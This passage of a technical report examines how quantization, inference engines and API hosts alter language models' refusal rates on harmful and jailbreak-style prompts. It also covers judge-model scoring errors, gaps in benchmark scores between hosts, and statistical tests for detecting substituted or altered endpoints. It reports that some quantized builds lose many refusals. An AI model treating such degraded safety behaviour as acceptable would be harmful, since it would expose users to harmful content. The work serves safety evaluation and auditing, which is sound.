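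Both shifts were specific to the rounding under this rule. The six random builds of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +0.4 points on average (95% interval −2.1 to +2.8), and the real build's shift was 5.8 points above that average. For Llama-3.2-3B, the random average was −1.1 points (−4.0 to +1.8), and the real build's shift was 9.1 points below it. The reversed builds moved in the opposite direction from the real ones, as expected, but neither of their shifts was significant by itself, so the conclusion depends on the random builds.

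The scaled errors support the same conclusion. In the six-weight example, the exact sum was −0.02, and the rounded weights gave −0.10. Half the errors would give −0.06 and the reversed errors +0.06, so the result changes linearly with the errors. The rates in Kaya's experiment were also nearly linear. Per unit of real error, the harmful rate rose by 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and compliance fell by 7.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

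There are only six random builds, and their results for Llama conflict. Two of the shuffled builds lowered compliance by 6 points or more, one Gaussian build raised it by 6.5, and none of these three intervals includes zero. The six shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the real build is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. Kaya's intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the small number of random builds. The data do not show that real rounding errors are more harmful or more helpful than other errors of the same size, but they suggest that many disturbances of this size can move Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by several points in either direction. That sensitivity may well be a property of the model even when the direction of the shift is not.

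Up to a third of Llama's drop might occur whatever the sign of the errors. Averaging the real and reversed builds leaves a shift of −3.3 points, with an interval from −6.6 to 0.0. The three shuffled builds alone average −4.8 points.

### Why unchanged likelihood did not rule out a shift

People who quantize models often check the result by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text. Kaya measured the probability that each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. With half the real errors, Llama's loss on these replies rose by 0.005 nats per token, so the typical probability of a token fell by about 0.5%. Kaya doubts that the usual check would detect a change this small. Yet the same build's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points, more than half of the full shift.

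The likelihood measure averages over every token of harmless replies, while compliance can depend on a few early tokens in replies to different prompts. When Kaya halved the errors, the extra loss also fell more than the shifts in behaviour did. It fell to about an eighth in Llama and less than a quarter in Qwen2.5-3B, while both shifts fell only to about half. Felicio's results on divergence and flips showed a similar pattern. A shift that still matters is therefore easier to miss with a likelihood check when the errors are small.

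The amount of likelihood a build lost also did not predict the size of its shift. Llama's default 4-bit build lost less likelihood than those of the other two models but had the largest shift. An MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more likelihood than the default 4-bit build, but its rate of harmful continuations changed by only 0.7 points.

In the cache experiments, perplexity was a poor guide to how many refusals a model had lost. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

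Measuring a model's activations has not been a reliable shortcut either. Earlier research found a direction in the activations that largely controls whether a model refuses. In both of Kaya's shifts, the real errors moved the activations along this direction as expected, but so did errors in other builds whose behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar found that every AWQ and GPTQ build had nearly the same direction as the original model, including builds that had lost most of their refusals.

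### Other quantizers at the same bit width

If a shift belongs to the particular errors, a different quantizer may remove it. Kaya's results confirm this, again in percentage points.

| 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | excluded as broken | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M, in llama.cpp | −1.2 | +2.5 |

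The claim that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complies less often is true of three of these five builds and unsupported for the other two. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama, so testing a quantizer on one model does not show how it will affect refusal in another.

Q4_K_M shifted neither model's behaviour, and its larger size does not seem to explain why. It used 5.0 bits per weight in these files, compared with 4.5 for the default. Another build of Qwen2.5-3B also used 5.0 bits, because it rounded in groups of 32, but its harmful continuations still rose by 4.1 points.

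The MXFP4 result for Llama fits less well with the view that the shift depends entirely on the particular errors. Kaya found that the MXFP4 errors were almost unrelated to those of the default build, with a median cosine similarity of 0.07. Yet both builds moved strongly towards refusal, and the GPTQ build did so to a lesser extent. The MXFP4 errors were also about a quarter larger, so some of the difference in the size of the shifts is unsurprising. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore tend somewhat towards refusal under coarse rounding, although the AWQ and Q4_K_M builds show that this tendency does not determine what a particular build will do.

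Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for the KV cache by changing how numbers share scales while keeping the number of bits the same. They found the layer whose quantization cost the most refusals, then compared one scale for the whole layer with a separate scale for each channel (one position in the key or value vectors). Their measure is

1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with one shared scale).

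For Mistral-7B, separate scales prevented 76.9% of the refusal losses at that layer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to outlier channels, which make a shared scale too coarse for the channels that matter for refusal. Separate scales helped less in other models, such as Qwen and Llama. The claim that Mistral-7B loses refusals with a 4-bit cache therefore needs to include the rule for sharing scales.

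### Errors in scoring refusals

Every result so far depends on who or what labels the replies. Kaya compared the judge model's labels with human labels in the test with a supplied beginning. They agreed on 78% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 81% of Llama's and 90% of Qwen3-4B's. Cohen's kappa accounts for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.60 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B, so both Qwen models fell below the minimum of 0.60 that Kaya had set in advance.

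The judge mostly erred by missing harm. It found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while human labelers found it in 38.3%.

A judge like this makes a shift look smaller. Let *s* be the share of harmful replies that it catches and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. If the true harmful rate is *p*, the judge reports

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*.

The measured shift is therefore the true shift multiplied by *s* − *f*. Of the Qwen2.5-3B replies that the judge labelled harmful, 86% to 92% also had a human label of harmful. Together with the two rates above, this implies that *s* was about 0.49 and *f* about 0.04, so a true shift of 10 points would be measured as about 4.5.

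The human labels gave a larger shift for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points instead of 6.2, but the interval is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4. This is because Kaya's sample for human labelling included all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two builds different labels, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had called both replies harmless. Each of those 25 pairs stands for about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points. The 101 pairs contribute only about 4.4 points to the estimate, so most of the 19.4 comes from a few of the 25 heavily weighted pairs. The direction of the shift is better supported than its size. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, also found a rise, of 11.0 points.

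Cutting off long replies caused many of the disagreements. Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build reached the limit. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply just before the cut. Human labellers marked these as harmful, but the judge tended to mark a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared in it. The human and judge labels differed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the others. When Kaya tripled the limit for 150 of the prompts, Qwen's shift rose from 4.0 to 6.0 points, and Llama's drop in the other test stayed at 10.7 points. The limit is therefore unlikely to have created the shifts.

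Kaya was the only human labeller, and saw the two replies side by side in random order without knowing which build wrote which. This protects the comparison from a preference for one build, but a second person might have drawn the line between refusing and complying elsewhere. No human labelled the replies behind Llama's shift on the jailbreak prompts, although Llama Guard's labels also show a drop there, of 7.2 points.

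The formula is valid only if the judge makes the same errors on both builds. A judge that searches for typical phrases can make very different errors if quantization changes the wording of refusals. Suppose that two builds each refuse 90% of requests, and that the judge recognizes 95% of the original's refusals but only 60% of the quantized build's. It would report refusal rates of 85.5% and 54%, a difference of 31.5 points, even though the true rates are equal.

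Something similar happened in the 51 combinations, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. For the GPTQ build of phi-2, an older Microsoft model, Banterhearts reports a refusal rate of 3.2% when measured by the phrase list and 41.9% when measured by the judge model. The refusal rate of the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points on the first measure and 44 on the second. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) found gaps of 64 to 71 points between the two measures for Mistral-7B at every GGUF level, so the phrase list worked poorly for that model even before quantization. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, reports a kappa of only 0.147 for agreement between automated classifiers and judge models.

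Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.873, and none of the builds that had lost refusals changed category. The losses are therefore unlikely to result from one judge's errors, but the two judges could share errors, and Kadadekar acknowledges that human labels are still needed.

### Two audits of Llama-3.2-3B

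AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B appear in both Kadadekar's audit and Kaya's study, with very different results.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 22.7 points fewer refusals | Compliance +1.0 point (−3.0 to +4.8) |
| GPTQ | 20.9 points fewer refusals | 5.2 points less compliance |
| Prompts | Direct harmful requests and jailbreaks | 400 jailbreak-style prompts |
| Quantizing tools | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm |
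| Scoring of these results | Typical refusal phrases | Judge model that reads the content |
| 16-bit baseline | Apparently run in Ollama | Run in the same engine as the 4-bit builds |

For GPTQ, the two results even point in opposite directions. Both studies may still be right, because nearly everything differs between them. The two AWQ builds are separate files made by separate programs, so their errors may have little in common. The prompts matter too, since Llama's shift in Kaya's study disappeared when the same jailbreak prompts came with a generic compliant opening.

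The last row of the table may be the most important. According to Banterhearts, the GGUF builds ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in transformers. The 16-bit baseline is part of the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ losses seem to combine the effects of quantization and a change of engine. Pape and colleagues found gaps of up to 16.6 points between these two engines without any quantization. A difference in the prompt template could affect refusals even more.

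The quality scores are another sign that something besides rounding may have changed. For the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, rose by 27 points. Banterhearts attributes such gains to the model complying with harmful requests instead of giving short refusals, but Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. *Technical Report 125 v3*, another of the project's reports, calls the gains artifacts of degenerate output. A different template or stopping rule in transformers could also produce the gains. Running the 16-bit weights in transformers on the same prompts would show how much of the loss in refusals remains. Until someone does this, the large losses are good evidence about those builds as Kadadekar ran them, but weaker evidence about AWQ and GPTQ as methods.

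In both studies, Q4_K_M changed judged refusal or compliance by less than 3 points in every model tested. This is encouraging, but the studies covered few models, all of them small. Kaya made the Q4_K_M files without an importance matrix, so a file made with one would need its own test. Banterhearts also reports that Q4_K_M lowered phrase-based scores by 3 to 10 points on three of the models.

### An affordable version of the test

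Few evaluators will build a full set of artificial errors, but a smaller design can still distinguish a result that several builds share from one specific to a single build. Computing power need not be an obstacle for small models, since Kaya ran everything on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory in about 108 hours.

The evaluator needs the 16-bit original, an 8-bit build and at least three 4-bit builds from different quantizers, all run in the same engine where possible. If one build requires another engine, the original has to be run in that engine too. Kaya did this by comparing a Q4_K_M build with a 16-bit file in llama.cpp. Two builds from the same quantizer with different group sizes are a poor substitute for builds from two quantizers, because their errors may be related.

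Every build receives the same prompts, and the original should neither refuse nor comply with nearly all of them. When Kaya supplied no beginning for the 562 harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with only 1.6% of them, which left little room to detect improvement. The set should also include harmless requests, some written in the style of the harmful ones, to show whether a build has become safer or merely refuses more. By Singh's formula, showing that a build stays within 5 points of its original takes about 460 prompts if 18.5% of labels change, the highest rate in Kaya's data at 4 bits.

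Two judge models from different families label every reply. The evaluator then reads the replies the judges disagree on, without knowing which build produced them, and a random sample of the replies they agree on. This sample should be larger than Kaya's 25 pairs per group, because its size determines how precisely the evaluator can correct for harm that both judges missed. The length limit should be high enough for replies to finish.

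The analysis starts with the 8-bit build. If its refusal rate shifts as much as those of the 4-bit builds, the cause is probably something other than coarse rounding, such as a template or a conversion fault. If its rate stays close to the original model's, each 4-bit build gets its own paired test and interval.

| Pattern in the 4-bit builds | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| One shifts and the others stay within the margin | The shift belongs to that build |
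| They shift in different directions | Each build needs its own result, and the model is sensitive to rounding |
| All shift in the same direction | The model may lean, at least with these quantizers and prompts |
| All stay within the margin | The rate is invariant across the builds tested |

Agreement among a few builds is weak evidence that a model's refusal rate tends to shift in one direction when quantized. If each direction were equally likely and the builds were independent, three builds would all shift the same way one time in four, and five builds one time in sixteen.

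A reversed build can strengthen that evidence with little extra work. The evaluator expands the 4-bit file to 16 bits and subtracts each restored weight from twice the original weight, which reverses the rounding error. For example, a weight of 0.31 that was restored as 0.30 becomes 0.32. This works for plain rounding but not directly for AWQ, which rescales the weights before rounding them. If the reversed build shifts in the same direction as the real one, the model itself probably tends to shift that way when its weights are rounded. If it shifts the other way, the direction comes from the errors in that file, and another file may not share it.

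## Evaluating a model served by someone else

Comparing quantizers or reversing rounding errors requires the model's files. Many evaluators instead use an application programming interface (API), through which they send prompts to someone else's servers and get back text, a token count and a bill. They can't see the number format, the engine, the other requests in the batch or the machine that ran the model, and the operator can change any of these without telling them.

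Hosts disclose little of this. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only two disclosed an optimisation that could alter the answers. Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching, and Together.ai mentioned quantization. More hosts now state a precision, but not all. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without written reasoning, lists the host and reported precision of each model, and several entries read "unknown". The study kept those endpoints on the assumption that a host running below FP8 would say so. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one host.)

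### Developers, hosts and routers

A developer may serve its own model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Third-party hosts download open weights and run them in an engine of their choice. A router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several hosts, which it chooses by default. Two questions from the same benchmark may then go to different companies, so the score averages over a mix of hosts that the evaluator doesn't know.

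*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports an extreme case on OpenRouter in October 2026. One endpoint listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave the answers of Google's Gemma 4, usually called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and billed exactly the token counts that Gemma 4's tokenizer produces. Four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that named no host returned that endpoint's token counts. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official FP8 release, and within a week the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

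Substitution seems to be rare among open models on OpenRouter, since 92 of the 96 endpoints that Parikh tested matched the advertised model. It may be much more common among gateways that resell access to closed models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on replies from the developers' own services and applied them to ten commercial gateways. The classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 replies, while at the nine gateways that offered GPT-5 the share ranged from 13% to 97%. A low share suggests that the gateway served another model, although a hidden prompt could also change the style of the replies enough to cause misclassification.

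### Measured gaps between hosts

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the choice of host changed the score of every open model Epoch AI tested. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the chart of 15 hosts, with accuracy around 80% at Together and Fireworks and below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

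Much of this gap probably comes from failed requests rather than worse answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Mancer and AtlasCloud both returned empty or truncated replies, and Mancer also returned rate-limit errors. A host that answers only half of the questions and gets 80% of those right would score 40%, even if it runs the same weights as a host that scores 80%. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI called it directly, but returned errors and truncated replies when called through OpenRouter.

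Epoch AI chose this scoring rule to show how hosts complicate benchmarking. It normally reruns failed requests before publishing a model's score. Dropping the failures would also distort the score. Truncation affects long answers most, and a model tends to write its longest answers to the hardest questions, so the remaining questions would be easier than the full set.

In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 problems, at the model's "high" reasoning setting. Willison (2025) recorded the results on 15 August and again five days later in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Each figure is the median of 32 runs, and each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

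| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Azure's 80% score was due to outdated software, not quantization. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at "medium". Updating vLLM closed the 13-point gap. A host serving gpt-oss at 4 bits may also just be running the official file, because OpenAI released the model with 4-bit expert weights. CompactifAI, by contrast, sells heavily compressed versions of open models, and Willison thinks this helps explain its score.

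Willison had no explanation for Amazon's result. In its own tests, Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter and performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A similar fault could have caused the earlier score, but nobody has shown that it did.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey, using data from the last quarter of 2025. Prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's own, but speed, maximum context length and error handling varied widely between hosts. When a request failed, some hosts returned a success status code and an empty reply, which evaluation software could mistake for the model's answer. Several models also became faster between their first and last weeks in the data. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service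 supplied the data. The survey did not compare the quality of the answers or check that the weights were the same, so it does not show how much the answers differ between hosts.

### A comparison of FP4 and FP8 endpoints

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* comes closer to isolating the effect of quantization. This audit set its main test in advance and named the host for every request. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in FP8, and two third-party hosts, DeepInfra and Parasail, served it in FP4. The audit gave each endpoint 30 hard mathematics problems three times. Z.ai's endpoint solved 88 of 90 attempts, and the FP4 endpoints solved 82 and 85.

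The main test counted answers that reached the 65,536-token limit without a conclusion. The FP4 endpoints produced five in total and Z.ai's FP8 endpoint produced none, but neither FP4 endpoint differed significantly from Z.ai's (p = 0.25 and 0.50). The choice of problems also favoured Z.ai, because the audit kept only problems that Z.ai's endpoint had already solved once, which excluded any that only an FP4 endpoint could solve.

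A separate statistical test did find that the text from both FP4 endpoints differed from Z.ai's. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek trained for FP4, the same test found no significant difference between DeepSeek's own endpoint and two third-party FP4 endpoints, one of them at DeepInfra. This is evidence against a fault in everything DeepInfra serves, but its setup for GLM 5.2 could still be faulty. Host and format changed together, so the audit can't separate their effects, but running the FP8 and FP4 files in one engine would.

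Reasoning settings are another explanation to rule out before attributing a difference between endpoints to quantization. Parikh sent the same requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash through 15 endpoints. The model reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 endpoints, 38% at one, and none at three. This difference could easily affect a mathematics benchmark score more than 4-bit rounding does.

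### Faults in a developer's own service

Using the developer's own service avoids third-party hosts, but the service can still change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had configured for a coming version with a much longer context window. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, the peak was 0.18%. Two evaluators who tested "Claude Sonnet 4" in that hour could have got different results depending on whether they used Anthropic's service or Bedrock. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong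 server, so repeated tests within a session could share the fault.

Another fault began on 25 August because some servers with Google's TPU chips were misconfigured. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The remaining fault came from mixed precision. Claude computes token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, and the compiler converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Different steps of the token-selection code could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the code dropped the most probable token. Anthropic noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround and deployed a rewrite that was supposed to fix the cause.

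The workaround had been hiding a separate bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Ordinary rounding error changes the order of tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but this bug could discard a token that was far more probable than the others. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to two other models. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools also changed the behaviour. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to FP32.

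Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, and it investigated because users complained. Anthropic says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark score may barely move. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account involves a change of weights or a deliberate change of number format. An evaluator who correctly noticed in late August that Claude had become worse would have been wrong to attribute the change to a new, more heavily quantized model.

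### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator using a router should name one host for every request and switch off fallbacks, which send requests elsewhere when that host is busy. If the host is busy, the evaluator then sees an error and can retry later, instead of getting an answer from an unknown substitute. *KBF* (2026), a method for recognising models by the limits of their knowledge, collects its reference answers this way, as Parikh did for the audit.

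Token counts can reveal text that a host adds to the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a model's official chat template locally, counts the tokens and compares the total with the one the host reports. Some templates insert the current date, which a host may legitimately leave out, so the method removes such text first. Parikh found 19 endpoints that billed more input tokens than other hosts of the same model for the same message. One of them, for Kimi K2.5, added 19 tokens, nearly all of which disappeared when Parikh supplied a system prompt. This suggests that the host used a default system prompt unless the caller supplied one.

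The check can miss added text that isn't billed. Five models reached through OpenRouter, including GPT-5.5, gave the current date even though the bill covered only the question. Reasoning-token counts are also unreliable at some hosts. In the FP4 audit, third-party hosts reported only about 57% to 68% of the reasoning tokens in the text they returned, although their billing totals were right.

The best reference for an open model is a copy that the evaluator runs on a known engine, with the same prompts and decoding settings. A few hundred prompts on rented GPUs may be enough, since the evaluator only needs to check the host, not repeat the whole evaluation. If the model is too large for the evaluator to run, the evaluator can use the developer's own service as the reference, although Epoch AI notes that the service's data security may be too weak for private test questions. For a closed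 model, the only reference is usually the same service at an earlier date.

Some developers publish tests for checking how others host their models. OpenAI includes a compatibility test with gpt-oss that shows whether a host has implemented features such as the tool-calling template correctly, and Moonshot AI offers a similar test for its Kimi models. Passing such a test rules out some common faults, but the host could still use different weights or a lower-precision cache.

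The evaluator should repeat the test over several days and at different hours. Azure's score rose by 13 points within five days, and Anthropic's routing fault was about twenty times as common in its worst hour as at the start. An evaluator comparing two hosts should alternate requests between them, so that a busy afternoon or a software update doesn't affect only one host's results. The flip rate between two days at one host serves as the noise floor for the flip rate between hosts.

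### A test of whether two endpoints match

An evaluator can also use Gao and colleagues' test to check whether an endpoint gives the same distribution of answers as a reference. The test uses only text and doesn't rely on a benchmark score.

The evaluator chooses a set of prompts, for example 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten completions of each from both the endpoint and the reference. Both use a temperature of 1 and the same length limit, such as 50 tokens. The test compares completions of the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes three averages of this count:

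- *A*, for two completions from the reference
- *B*, for two completions from the endpoint
- *C*, for one completion from each

The distance between the two sources, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If the sources have the same distribution, completions from different sources resemble each other as much as completions from the same source, so *A*, *B* and *C* should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

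Suppose the prompt is a request for a colour in one word. The reference returns "red" and "blue" half the time each, while the endpoint returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and two endpoint answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An answer from the reference matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. The distance is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. Comparing only the most common answers would be much less informative, because "red" is also one of the reference's most common answers.

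A small sample gives a distance above zero by chance, so the test must account for how large a distance chance can produce. One way to estimate this is to pool all the completions, deal them at random into two new groups and compute the distance again. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of them that gave a distance at least as large as the original.

In simulations with five models, a test using ten completions per prompt had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% at a significance level of 5%. The differences tested included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and hidden watermarks in the text. Power was much lower for detecting a switch from FP32 to FP16. It also fell when the test compared characters instead of tokens, as it must when an API returns only text.

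Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the FP32 and the FP16 weights and flagged it only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a difference. Perplexity's endpoints failed every comparison, and their completions were less varied than the reference's. A host that ignored the requested temperature could produce that result with unmodified weights.

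Passing the test is also weak evidence that an endpoint is unaltered, since at 77% power the test would miss nearly a quarter of altered endpoints. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found much lower power, below 20%, for detecting quantization in smaller models. It also found large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable host, and concluded that differences between engines can produce false results.

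Exact equality is the wrong standard for most evaluations. Two honest hosts with different kernels have slightly different distributions, and with enough samples the test would distinguish them. As with McNemar's test, a significant result alone does not show that the difference matters. The distance between the distributions is a little more informative, but in Gao and colleagues' coding test it was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

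### Newer tests of identity and change

Later tests reduce the number of requests to the endpoint or allow for legitimate differences between hosts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the endpoint and about 100 from a local copy. If both sample from the same distribution, the endpoint's response is equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. *DiFR*'s own method checks the host's work more directly by using a shared random seed, which requires the host's cooperation.

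Hidden prompts can make tests of equality reject the right model. Parikh reports from *AgentProv* that when the right model had an added system prompt, Gao and colleagues' test rejected it 67% of the time and the rank-based test rejected it 53% of the time.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore compare an endpoint with a range of legitimate ways to run the model. They assume that a host's settings shift all of its answers together, while a host that secretly sends some requests to another model produces a few answers that stand out. Their test runs the claimed model locally and measures how improbable each answer is under that model, in standard deviations from the value expected for the model's own text. It then finds the temperature at which the answers as a group look typical, and counts those that are still too improbable by more than three standard deviations. The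 limit for this count is set using local answers generated with 16 to 19 combinations of temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, calibrated on the same range, never detected it in the main comparisons. The range has to be wide because even developers don't always serve the plain model. The developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B seemed to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5, and when the range didn't include penalties, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits.

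But accepting a wide range of configurations as legitimate makes quantization hard to detect. *API-TAIL* includes FP8 and INT4 weights in that range, and it almost never flagged FP4 endpoints on answers of up to 30 tokens. On longer answers it flagged five FP4 endpoints for Gemma in 2% to 53% of audits, but four of these also did not apply the requested temperature. To detect a change of format, an evaluator would have to remove quantized weights from the range, and would then need to know much more about the host's other settings.

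Parikh's method identifies which model is answering rather than testing whether two distributions are equal. It sends requests such as "Name a sound" and compares the one-word answers with those of 94 known models. With forty answers, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time. In the audit, 18 endpoints differed significantly from other hosts of the same model but still matched the claimed model. The method can therefore confirm that an endpoint serves the named model without confirming which build it serves.

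Tests for silent updates compare an endpoint with its own past. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only text. It finds prompts on which the model is nearly tied between two first tokens, then tracks how often each appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method. Near ties make the test sensitive for the same reason they make benchmark answers unstable, so a harmless kernel change could also trigger it. An alarm is a reason to rerun the behavioural test, but it doesn't show that the new answers will be worse.

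## Reporting the numeric setting and wording the claim

Readers can judge how far a published score applies only if they know how the evaluator ran the model. In a literature survey, Pape and colleagues found that many papers do not even name the engine.

### What papers disclose

The survey began with more than 35,000 papers that five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing accepted from 2023 to 2025. A keyword search selected those that mention language models, and a judge model identified 9,018 of these whose researchers had run open-weight text models themselves. The judge model also looked for code links and engine names, and a separate program checked whether each GitHub repository had a file specifying the software it needs.

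The table's counts come from Pape and colleagues, who sort papers into four tiers, from no code and no named engine (Tier 0) to code with a software specification (Tier 3). "No usable code" includes 460 papers whose GitHub repositories had disappeared or held no source code.

| What a reader can find | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub with a software specification | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code on GitHub without one | 1,778 | 20% |
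| A link to another site, which the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7% |
| No usable code, but the name of the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code and no engine name | 1,717 | 19% |

Of the 2,257 papers with no code link, 820 (36%) named the engine. The 3,860 repositories with a specification make up 63% of all GitHub links and 68% of those that still led to source code.

These figures probably overstate disclosure in some ways and understate it in others. The survey accepted even a makefile as a software specification. A specification may list vLLM without a version number, and it rarely includes the GPU, the batch size or the launch options. But the survey counted engine names only for papers without usable code, so some of the 1,778 papers in the second row may name their engine in the text. The survey did not count how many papers state the number format, the detail that matters most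 for claims about quantization.

The judge model also made mistakes, sometimes counting a promise to release code as a real repository. Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage and agreed with the judge on 88% of its decisions about relevance, 96% about code and 94% about engines. Errors of this size could move the percentages by several points, but they would not change the conclusion that many papers omit the engine.

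The judge was itself a quantized model, a 4-bit AWQ build of Qwen3-235B. The paper gives the model's exact file name, inference engine and version (vLLM 0.13.0), and decoding method.

### Disclosure lists for three kinds of access

Pape and colleagues recommend different disclosures depending on how much of the system the evaluator controls.

| Access | What to report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding parameters, handling of the prompt template, relevant optimization settings and, where possible, a container or a list of exact software versions |
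| Managed service | Provider, exact model identifier, evaluation date, all API parameters, and any model revision or system fingerprint that the service exposes |
| Router | Router and API version, routing policy, the provider and model behind each request where available, the use of retries and fallbacks, exact request parameters and response metadata |

A system fingerprint is a code that a host returns with each answer and updates when it changes its serving setup. The paper advises evaluators to repeat important tests on services whose hidden parts may change, and to treat the results as time-dependent.

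It also asks researchers to publish the score for every item, so that others can run paired tests, and to report variation between runs of one engine separately from differences between engines. Masoudian and colleagues similarly ask researchers to report the engine, its version and the full generation configuration.

"Relevant optimization settings" can cover a great deal, because the model file alone does not determine the arithmetic, as two unofficial builds of Kimi K3 show. According to the page for *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, changing one environment variable switches the same file from 8-bit to 16-bit activations. The *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* file stores a separate activation scale for each tensor, but SGLang reduces these to one per layer when it loads the model. Reporting only the file would omit both facts. The simplest remedy is to publish the complete launch command, as the page for the 2.5-bit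 build does. That command sets the cache precision, turns on prefix caching and limits the server to 128 simultaneous sequences.

### Official guidance

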